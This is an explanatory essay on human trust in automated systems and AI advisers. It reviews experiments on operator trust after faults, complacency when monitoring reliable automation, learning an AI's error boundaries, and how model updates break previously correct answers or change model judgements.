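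The link between trust and use was less stable. Trust correlated at 0.31 with time spent in automatic mode in Study I, but at only 0.09 in Study III, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the 0.31 is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated 324 ratings from nine people as independent. Operators also differed greatly in Study I, where three used only the automatic pump and three used only manual control. The nine operators averaged 64% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 12% in the original experiment. The pump's errors hardly changed this share, which stayed between 60% and 68%.

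### Do unpredictable faults cost more trust?

In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) wrote that a fault's effect on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size. They cited experiments by Muir and Moray, and later work by Moray and colleagues, in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error. They explained that an operator can work around a systematic fault. They also cited Riley's finding that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

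Muir and Moray's results support part of this claim. As Jieun Lee summarises them, operators trusted the accurate pump most, the pump with a constant error less, and the pump with a variable error least. The ranking was the same for control errors and display errors. Trust also grew over repeated runs when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when its error varied. These results show that variable errors were worse for trust than constant ones, but not that a small variable error was worse than a large constant one.

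The replications had mixed results. The next table shows averages of the overall trust ratings that Jieun Lee reports for the nine versions of the plant.

| Pump's error | Control, Study I | Control, Study III | Display, Study I | Display, Study III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Constant | 76.3 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Variable | 80.3 | 81.3 | 74.9 | 74.7 |

For the display, the order matches the original, and the drop in trust from no error to variable error was statistically significant in both studies. (The text of the thesis gives a smaller drop for Study III, from 88.33 to 84.19, than its table does.) For the pump's control, a variable error made almost no difference to trust. A constant error lowered it by four to six points, but these differences were not statistically significant.

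The sizes of the errors probably explain much of this. The constant control error was five times the standard deviation of the variable one, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of predictability. At 20 litres a second, the pump with the constant error was off by 2 litres a second, while the pump with the variable error was typically off by about 0.3, an amount that is easy to overlook. In Study I, nine of the 12 participants said they knew there were errors but couldn't say how the control errors differed from the display errors.

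Operators apparently didn't learn to correct the constant error either. In Study I they successfully pasteurised an average of 90.8% of the milk with the constant control error and 95.1% with the variable one. In Study III the figures were 83.6% and 89.2%. Operators can predict a constant error only after they work out what the constant is, and until then its constancy doesn't help them offset its larger size.

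Ratings of trust in the display itself raise a further doubt. In Study III they averaged 74.8 when the display was accurate, 73.3 when it had a constant error and 59.6 when the error varied. Perhaps operators noticed when the reading jumped about, while a reading that was always 10% too high looked normal. If so, the constant error reduced trust only slightly because operators missed it, and their trust was misplaced. An operator who knows about the error and allows for it, by contrast, has good reason to go on using the pump.

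There is some evidence that unpredictable faults in displays reduce trust more than predictable ones, but almost none that the same is true of faults in the pump's control. A fairer test would use errors of equal size and include some operators who had been told about them.

Jieun Lee's driving experiment, Study II, came closer to the second condition. It varied how much drivers knew about a partly automated car, and whether the car failed because of a design limitation or a malfunction. Drivers can learn about a limitation in advance, such as difficulty detecting lane markings in bad weather. Jieun Lee expected trust to recover after a limitation but not after a malfunction. The thesis concludes that users probably care more about whether a failure carries a critical risk than about its type. This is plausible, because a driver has more to lose than the operator of a simulated pump.

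*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two newer experiments on a different kind of error. Participants used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. They were supposed to close it if six inches or more fell. The forecast was 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants could also see the raw data. In the first experiment, with 208 people, the errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather. In the second, with 163, they came from the algorithm's miscalculations, which participants with the raw data had some chance of spotting.

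Short had suggested that people might forgive errors due to the weather more readily than those due to the algorithm. Overall, participants reported high trust in the forecasts, and greater reliability increased their trust, use of the forecast and accuracy. But each person saw only one type of error, and the types can be compared only across separate experiments, so the evidence about the effect of error type is weak. Neither experiment compared a constant error with a variable one.

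Short's task does help illustrate Muir and Moray's finding that harmless errors reduce trust. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, it is wrong by two inches, but the school rightly stays open. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, it is wrong by the same amount but leads to the wrong decision. A user who judges the forecast only by the decisions it leads to would ignore the first error. Muir and Moray's operators would probably have trusted the forecast less after either error.

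### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray studied the timing of these changes in 1992, using a design described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each either automatically or by hand. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray then modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred.

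If output stays steady, a simple equation of this type is

$$T_t = a\,T_{t-1} + (1-a)\,T^{*} - d\,F_t.$$

Here $T_t$ is trust on trial $t$, and $T^{*}$ is the level at which it settles without faults. $F_t$ is 1 if there is a fault and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is how much a fault immediately lowers trust. The parameter $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly trust changes. After a single fault, the gap between $T_t$ and $T^{*}$ shrinks by the same fraction on every trial, so trust recovers exponentially.

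As an invented example, suppose trust has settled at 80 out of 100, a fault lowers it by 30 points, and $a$ is 0.75. Trust falls to 50 on the trial with the fault. Each later trial closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 80, so trust rises to 57.5, 63.1, 67.3 and 70.5 over the next four trials. The operator regains half of the lost trust within three trials, and after ten trials trust is back to 78.3. If a second fault comes on the fourth trial after the first, trust drops to 40.5 instead of 50, because it had not fully recovered.

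A persistent fault lowers trust gradually. If it takes only 5 points off trust but occurs on every trial, trust falls from 80 to 75, 71.3 and 68.4, and eventually settles at 60. If the operator learns to work around the fault, so that it takes off only 1 point a trial, trust climbs back towards 76 even though the pump is no better. Lee and See describe a similar pattern in the experiments, where trust in a machine with a chronic fault declined until operators understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. The equation doesn't include that understanding, so a modeller has to lower $d$ by hand. The equation can therefore describe the effect of a foreseeable fault but can't explain it.

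John D. Lee's dissertation tested such models in more detail. In its first experiment, both temporary and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. In later experiments, a model combining trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. Trust alone doesn't explain this fit, because the model also included each operator's bias, which matched general attitudes to automation. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had more confidence in themselves than trust in the machine.

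It is less clear how fully trust recovers. According to Jieun Lee, Lee and Moray found that trust did not return to its previous level, while several later studies of automated driving found that it recovered fully. In one of these, Kraus and colleagues reported in 2019 that a rare request for the driver to take over reduced trust only briefly before it continued to grow. The results may differ partly because a request to take over is a milder event than a pump failing without warning.

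A single equation also doesn't suit everyone. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* points out that two people with the same trust at one moment can react quite differently to what happens next. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes earlier work in which a first-order linear model fitted the average person's trust, which stabilised with repeated use. But averages can hide people who lose trust after one error and never regain it. Researchers have also found that failures move trust more than successes do. To allow for this, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, with coefficients specific to each supervisor, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

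### Trust that matches the machine

Whether an operator is right to lose trust after a fault depends on what the machine can do. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They treat trust as an attitude and, like Mayer and colleagues, distinguish it from behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

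Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them.

Trust that matches a system's average reliability can still be wrong in particular cases. System A from the earlier example fails on 100 of its 1,000 documents, all of them handwritten. A user who is 90% confident in every result has the right level of trust on average, but he is too confident about the handwritten documents and not confident enough about the others. Lee and See would say his trust has poor resolution, meaning it barely distinguishes between levels of capability. They also want trust to be specific to particular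 functions and to keep up with changes over time. In the numerical example, the operator still distrusts the pump several trials after its fault has gone. Someone whose trust changes that slowly could also keep trusting a system after it has deteriorated.

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. For an autopilot, performance is its record of holding a course, process is how it calculates its corrections, and purpose is the kind of flying its designers built it for. Jieun Lee matches performance to Muir's predictability, process to dependability, and purpose to faith. A pilot can learn from performance how the autopilot has done in familiar conditions. To judge whether it will cope with its first storm, the pilot also needs to know something about how it works and what it is for.

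This is one reason no single reliability figure separates machines that people trust from those they don't. Lee and See found estimates that trust drops sharply below 90%, 70% or 60% reliability, depending on the system and the setting. They also cite evidence that people can learn to trust more selectively. Training air traffic controllers on how a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate. Pilots who knew that predictions about aircraft were only partly reliable divided their attention better between the predictions and the raw data. The milk plant's operators in Study I had much less information, since the experimenter told them only that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants.

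## Monitoring a machine that is almost always right

Operators have much less reason to monitor a machine with a long record of steady work than one they know is only partly reliable. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America tested whether such a record makes people worse at catching the failures that remain. Their results are the main experimental challenge to the idea that consistency always helps the user.

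### Constant and varying reliability

Aviation researchers had already blamed some incidents on complacency, meaning that pilots stopped checking because they wrongly assumed all was well. But attributing an incident to complacency afterward can't show that the machine's good record caused the lapse. To test this, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation and varied how reliable the machine was.

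Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the meters drifted from its normal position. Software usually detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

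| Group | Faults the software caught | Faults left to the person, per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 |
| Varying | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

In the first ten minutes, people using software with constant reliability did about as well at catching its failures as people using software whose reliability varied. In every later ten-minute block, the varying-reliability group caught significantly more failures, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the software off. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the varying-reliability group.

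*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. When people had two other tasks besides watching the meters, they were substantially worse at catching failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching the meters was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

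"Constant" here describes only the failure rate. A participant whose software missed two faults in every 16 could not know which two it would miss. If it had always missed faults on the same meter, he could have watched that meter and ignored the rest. So the experiments are evidence against relying on a steady average, but not against the value of predictable failures.

### Why people stop looking

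To explain the effect, Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view becomes harder to change if the device behaves the same way each time. This is less likely to happen with software whose performance changes every ten minutes.

Attention probably matters too, because the effect disappeared when people had only one task. A fault that the machine misses stays visible for ten seconds, so someone who looks at the meters every 12 seconds would see 83% of these faults, and someone who looks every 30 seconds would see only a third. With two such faults in ten minutes, even the person who looks every 12 seconds would find something wrong at most once in 25 looks, while the joystick needs constant correction. People who stop looking also get little sign of their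 mistake, because a fault they overlook disappears by itself.

Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible, and it counts as complacency only if the checking is insufficient. The experiment partly controls for this, because people in both conditions faced an average of 4.5 failures per block when the two halves of the constant condition are combined. The number of failures therefore doesn't explain the difference in how many failures people caught.

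Two results fit the attention account less well. If people look where they expect errors, those with the less reliable constant software should have caught more of its failures than those with the more reliable version. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference, but the test was weak, with 24 people spread over several subgroups. May and colleagues did find in 1993 that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. The second result is that people in the constant condition did no better at the joystick or fuel tank tasks. They may have given those tasks more attention without improving, or been less attentive overall.

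Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They linked it to automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because an aid gave no warning, or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. They argued that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias.

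Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with an aid that identified faults. They varied how long people used the aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. The aid's failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did. One failure may therefore increase checking more than a long run of correct recommendations reduces it, at least until trust recovers.

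### Fewer failures, as many uncaught errors

A failure does harm when the machine makes an error and the person misses it. If the machine fails on a share $p$ of cases and the person catches a share $d$ of those failures, the share of uncaught errors is

$$u = p(1-d).$$

Suppose people catch 80% of faults when the software leaves seven per block, but only 30% when it leaves two. The first figure is close to the detection rate in the varying condition, and the second is invented. People would then miss $7\times0.2=1.4$ faults per block with the worse software and $2\times0.7=1.4$ with the better software, so removing five of the seven faults would not make the operator any safer.

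Complacency can cancel an improvement from mediocre to good reliability, but not one from mediocre to nearly perfect, because even someone who never looks can't miss more faults than the software leaves. Once the software leaves fewer than 1.4 of the 16 faults, which means a reliability above about 91%, the more reliable machine is safer even with nobody watching.

That limit applies only while the machine keeps working. If the software stops altogether, the operator has to catch all 16 faults himself. At a detection rate of 80%, he misses about three, and at 30% he misses about 11. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore warned that complacency could matter after a total failure even if the software had been more than 99% reliable until then. Most people learn little about this risk from ordinary use, because it becomes visible only when the software breaks down.

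A falling detection rate can also make checking a waste of money. The user of system B, which makes 50 random mistakes in 1,000 results, did best by checking everything for $1,000, but that assumed he caught every mistake. If he catches only a third of them, the 33 or so he misses cost him about $1,667, and with the cost of checking he spends about $2,667. That is more than the $2,500 he would lose by not checking at all. Checking everything saves money only if he catches more than 40% of the mistakes.

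With system A, the user finds an error every time he checks a handwritten document, which reminds him why he is checking. Foreseeable failures should therefore keep users more attentive than random ones do, as well as requiring fewer checks. The flight simulation didn't test this effect on attention, but it follows if people pay attention where they find errors.

### When an aid is worse than none

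An unreliable enough aid can make its user do worse than he would alone. In a 2007 review of experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability. The software in the low-reliability condition of the flight simulation, at 56.25%, would be well below that threshold.

The estimate is much less precise than it sounds. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) made a more formal estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. From 12 studies, they estimated that an aid starts to help at 65% reliability. The 95% confidence interval was 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with an aid helping even when it is wrong more often than right.

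Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a correct response. Suppose software examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which ten are on course for a conflict. It warns of eight of these and gives 20 false alarms. Its reliability is 97.8% if the 970 pairs it correctly ignored are counted. But the aircraft in most of those pairs may be far apart, and if the 970 are excluded, the software is right in eight cases out of 30, or 27%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the real software, whose reliability was above their whole confidence interval when such pairs were counted and below it when they were not. Controllers may care more about the share of alarms that are genuine, which is 29% in this example, but the 12 studies showed no reliable link between that share and the benefit of an aid.

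Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could see the raw data and knew, from training or instructions, that the aid made mistakes. Their figure may not hold for someone who has only the machine's answer, or who thinks it never makes mistakes. It also can't be the same for everyone, since a person who is right 60% of the time without help could gain from an aid that would only mislead someone who is right 95% of the time.

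According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), people may keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. They also rely too little on very good aids. When an aid is more reliable than its user, the two together do better than the user alone but worse than the aid alone.

### Mistakes that look easy to avoid

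Some errors reduce trust more than their number would justify. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson asked people to look for targets with an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it either missed targets or gave false alarms, and it did so on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, and they disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help.

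They seem to have reasoned that an aid that misses an obvious target can't be much good at finding a hidden one. This is sensible when judging a colleague, because most people who can do hard sums can also do easy ones. But different things may be hard for a machine than for a person, as when language models get simple questions wrong, and then the inference fails.

People's trust therefore depends on the errors they notice. A mistake on an easy case is fairly harmless if users can see it and correct it, but they may keep trusting the aid after a mistake on a difficult case because they can't tell that it happened. If an aid makes mistakes only on difficult cases, users could come to trust it more than they should and see no reason to trust it less.

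### Ways to keep people checking

If varying reliability keeps people alert, a designer might consider varying it on purpose. With the numbers above, software that alternates between missing two and seven faults per block misses an average of 4.5. People who detect 80% of those would miss 0.9 per block, compared with 1.4 when the software's reliability is constantly high. But they would have to correct 3.6 faults per block themselves, up from 0.6.

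Making a very good machine less reliable to keep its operators alert would do more harm than good. Software that is 99% reliable leaves 0.16 faults per block, even if nobody monitors it. Lowering its reliability to that of the low condition in every other block would raise the average to about 3.6. The operators would be more alert, but they would still miss about 0.7 faults per block, over four times as many as the 99% reliable software would leave on its own.

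Designers could instead hand the whole task back to the operator from time to time. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between manual work and ten-minute periods with one of the three tasks automated, while a control group of six had no automation. Automation made some of the remaining manual work easier, and people showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. But they noticed only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities in the automation, and the experiment didn't test whether periods of manual work would help them notice more.

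A more direct approach is to show how confident the machine is in each answer, so that people know where to look. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and marks 15 as doubtful. Four of the five errors are among those 15, so a reviewer who checks only the marked answers will be looking at an error about one time in four. If errors that frequent keep him alert enough to catch 80% of the ones he sees, he catches 3.2 on average and leaves 1.8 of the original five. A reviewer who checks all 100 but grows careless and catches only a third of the errors leaves 3.3.

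The advantage depends on how many of the errors are marked. If the marks cover only two of the five, the first reviewer leaves 3.4 errors and does slightly worse than the second. He may also stop looking at unmarked answers, just as participants in the flight simulation stopped looking at the meters when the light was green. That light also signaled confidence, and it stayed on whenever the software missed a fault.

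The participants could see at a glance that a pointer was out of place, but someone reviewing a fluent AI summary has to go back to the source to find out that it is wrong. Each check takes longer and competes more with the reviewer's other work, and complacency appeared when monitoring competed with other tasks. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. Two people who each independently catch a third of the errors would together catch 56%, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and a reviewer may check less if he knows that a colleague will look too.

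Complacency doesn't always outweigh the benefit of a better machine. With Short's snowfall forecasts, people relied more on the forecast when it was more reliable, but their decisions were still more accurate. Those participants, though, had a specific decision to make each time, which was whether to close a school. Someone who supervises an AI system while doing other work is closer to the position of the people with the joystick and the fuel tanks.

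## Learning where an AI adviser errs, and what an update does to that knowledge

Participants in the flight simulation had no way to tell which faults their software would miss. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied a more hopeful case, in which an AI adviser's mistakes follow a pattern that people have a chance to learn.

### A game with a fallible adviser

The experiments used a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it, or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

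Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16. Computing earns nothing. Players see the result after every choice. The rule for which objects are defective is random, so players can't learn to judge the objects themselves. They can make money only by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

With these payoffs, accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right 75% of the time, a player who sees no pattern in its mistakes does best to compute every time, which earns nothing, while a player who knows that all the mistakes are on small circles can earn $3 per 100 objects.

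Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't really trying, which left about 19. They probably also dropped some people who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

### Which boundaries people can learn

Players' earnings moved closer to the maximum possible as they practised, but one worker's log shows that she learnt unevenly. Marvin, the AI adviser, was wrong about small circles of any colour. She first learnt to distrust its advice about small red circles but kept accepting it about small blue ones. She then learnt to override those too, wrongly accepted advice about a small red circle once more, and only afterwards acted on the full rule. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds, and each time she accepted wrong advice she lost as much as she earned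 by accepting correct advice four times.

That was an easy case, with three visible features. If each feature has two values, there are only 12 possible rules of the form "small and circle", compared with 60 for six features. If Marvin can fail on either of two such combinations, three features allow up to 66 pairs of rules. Consistent with these counts, players earned less when they could see more features, and less when Marvin failed on two combinations (say, red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one.

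Bansal and colleagues recommend "parsimonious" error boundaries, which are simple to state. By their definition, adding alternatives ("or") or conditions ("and") makes a boundary less simple. But for a given number of features, players did better when the boundary had more conditions, because the errors were more specific. This is evidence against systems that fail in several unrelated ways, but not against a system with one weakness that takes a long phrase to describe.

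The researchers also varied whether Marvin always erred inside the boundary or only sometimes. The last two columns of the table follow from the payoffs.

| Errors inside the boundary | Errors outside it | Average result of accepting inside | Average result of accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
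| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When Marvin never erred outside the boundary, the share of players who made the best choice rose with practice and eventually reached 100%, although less regular errors made the boundary harder to learn. When Marvin erred on both sides, the share stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that players found this kind of boundary hard to learn. Another possible reason is that even a player who knew the boundary had little to gain by using it, because accepting outside it earned only a cent on average, with a 16-cent loss about one time in seven.

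Errors can also look irregular because the user can't see what sets them off. A program that advises a doctor may fail whenever a certain trend appears in records she hasn't looked at. Showing her the trend might help, but it would also give her one more feature to track.

Users of a general-purpose chatbot probably have a harder time learning where it errs than Marvin's players did. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of students who try to learn a chatbot's error boundary by using it for homework. Nobody gives them a short list of features to consider, and they may start with wrong guesses about which tasks are hard for such a system. They may learn that an answer was wrong only when they get the homework back, if at all. The discouraging results for many features and irregular errors therefore probably apply to chatbots better than the finding that practice leads people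 to the right rule.

### An update that helps careless users and hurts careful ones

What a user learns about an error boundary applies to one version of a system. In related experiments that Bansal and colleagues describe, replacing a model with a more accurate one could make the person and the AI perform worse together. This happened when the new model made mistakes on cases that the old one had got right. Their measure of this is a compatibility score:

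$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, the new version is right on 90, and both are right on 72. Then $C = 72/80 = 0.9$. The new version corrects 18 of the old one's 20 mistakes but fails on 8 cases where the user had learnt to trust the adviser. With Marvin's payoffs, players would earn the following per 100 cases.

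| Player's policy | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 cents | 200 cents |
| Accept only where the old version was right | 320 cents | 160 cents |
| Accept only where the new version is right | – | 360 cents |

The update halves the earnings of a player who had learnt the old boundary perfectly and keeps using it. Each of the 8 broken cases costs him 20 cents: the 4 he used to earn plus the 16 he now loses. The 18 corrections bring him nothing, since he still presses "compute" on those cases. A player who never learnt the boundary and accepts all of Marvin's advice gains 200 cents from the update. If the first player needs 100 cases to work out the new boundary, and earns 160 cents meanwhile, he needs another 400 cases to make up the loss.

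A score of 0.9 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a compatibility score is informative only when compared with the new version's accuracy. If the new version's mistakes were unrelated to the old one's, it would still be right on about 90% of any group of cases, including the 80 that the old version got right. That gives 72 shared cases and a score of 0.9. So in this example, knowing where the old version succeeded doesn't help the user predict where the new one will.

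Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for newly introduced mistakes. One way to write the quantity that training minimises is

$$L=\sum_i \ell_i\,(1+\lambda c_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ measures the new model's error on example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it didn't. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary training. With $\lambda=1$, breaking a correct answer counts as much as leaving two old mistakes in place.

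This penalty can reduce accuracy. Compare the update above with a more cautious one that corrects only 7 old mistakes but adds no new ones, so it is right on 87 cases. If every mistake has $\ell_i=1$, the first update scores $2+8(1+\lambda)=10+8\lambda$ and the second scores 13, so any $\lambda$ above 0.375 favours the cautious one. A player who keeps using the old boundary would earn 320 cents with the cautious update instead of 160 with the first, but a player who learns each new boundary would earn 348 instead of 360. The best penalty therefore depends on whether users will notice the change and learn the new boundary, which developers may not know.

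The harm from an update also depends on the user, since a new error doesn't affect someone who never encounters it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty for new errors to individual users and found that this can improve the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility. In one set of tests, in which the "users" were categories of people such as wives and unmarried people, the improvement ranged from 3.9% for one category to 60.5% for another.

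### Right answers that language models lose

Language models also lose right answers when they are updated. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small models that anyone can download and counted "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one didn't. The share of right answers lost is $1-C$.

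| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (simpler maths) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MBPP (programming) | +2.2 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |

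The size of an update's accuracy gain is a poor guide to how many right answers are lost. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma gained seven times as many points as Qwen and still lost about a quarter of the answers it had previously got right. Losses were small where the old model was already right about nine times out of ten, as Qwen2.5 was on GSM8K. *MUSCLE* (2024) found losses of more than 60% in some updates, and larger losses when the accuracy gain was small. Its remedy, a small trained addition to the model called an adapter, reduced the losses while keeping most of the gains.

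These figures somewhat overstate the damage to users, because a model that is unsure of a multiple-choice answer may get it right by luck, and a user could hardly have learnt to rely on that. On MMLU-Pro, the lost answers tended to be ones in which the old model had low confidence. The Qwen update's compatibility score on that benchmark was 0.71, far above the new model's accuracy of about 0.44, so the old model's successes were still a useful guide to the new one's. In programming, however, the old model's confidence was often little better than chance at predicting which answers the update would break.

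Sheng and Lu also tested sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one had answered correctly. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

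All the models in these tests have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The results show that lost answers are common in updates of this kind, but they don't give a rate for today's largest models.

### Changed behaviour in commercial models

The best recent evidence on large commercial models concerns changed judgements rather than lost answers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the accept-or-reject verdict on at most five papers, so chance variation explains little of these drops.

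The change was consistent in direction, since no paper moved up in any of six further comparisons. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers also had a correlation of 0.73, so an editor who used only the ranking would notice much less change than one who accepted every paper above a fixed score. But telling the model what share of papers to accept wouldn't fix the problem. When Guo put a 30% acceptance rate in the instructions, the gap between the two versions was 79 points.

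These results don't show that the later versions make more mistakes. On the main sample of 24 papers, 31% of human reviews were on the accept side, compared with 82% of Opus 4.6's and 12% of Opus 5.5's, so the older model looks too generous and the newer one too strict. Guo advises users to stick to one version, report which one they used, and recheck any score threshold against human decisions for each new version. Five Opus versions were released between February and September 2026, so a user who adopted each one would have had to repeat that check every time.

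Other, less detailed comparisons support the same conclusion. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed open chat models through 40 steps from one generation to the next. Their scores on trustworthiness tests changed by 8 points on average and fell in 47.5% of the steps. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same materials-science task over 18 months and found variation of up to 43% for GPT-4o but 9% for GPT-4. Some of this variation may be ordinary differences between runs.

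Time alone does not always change a chatbot's judgements much. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that waiting a month changed them less than switching to a different chatbot did. The main exception was Mistral, whose scores moved more after its system changed.

### Fixed versions and unannounced changes

Software that calls a commercial model refers to it by name. Some names include a date and are supposed to mean one fixed version. Others are general, and the provider can point them at an updated model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such general name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

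A dated model name should prevent this, and probably does in most cases. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o behaved differently in June 2026 than in May, and infers that the provider had silently updated it. This evidence is weak because it comes from eight runs in each month, without confirmation from the provider. A change elsewhere in the provider's systems could have had the same effect.

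Providers also don't keep fixed versions available forever, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that they may retire or update a version without notice. If a provider announces a retirement date, customers can run the old and new versions side by side before they switch. Someone who downloads an open model can keep it unchanged indefinitely, but its mistakes also stay unfixed.

People who use a model through an ordinary app may not know when it has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with a face-search tool. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly picked one of two models for each. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, but the newer one was much better at finding the right person.

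After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. Seven of the eight searches used a new photograph, so people could not easily tell a change of model from a change of photograph. Chatbot users have the same difficulty whenever they ask a new question.

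Telling users about an update can help restore their trust, but it doesn't teach them what changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept their trust after an update that made the system worse, and another in which simply telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. In the example with Marvin's payoffs, a player who hears only that the new version is 90% accurate might accept everything and earn 200 cents. If he learns which 8 cases the update broke, he can earn 288 cents, and if he also learns which 18 it fixed, he can earn 360.

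Providers can't supply such a list for every customer, because they don't know what each one uses the model for. A customer can build a partial list by keeping 100 old tasks with checked answers and running them through the new version. If the old version got 80 of them right and the new version fails on 8 of those 80, the true share of previously working tasks that now fail could be anywhere from about 5% to 19% (a 95% confidence interval). That is enough to warn the customer that old habits need checking, though 8 failures may be too few to reveal the new pattern of errors.

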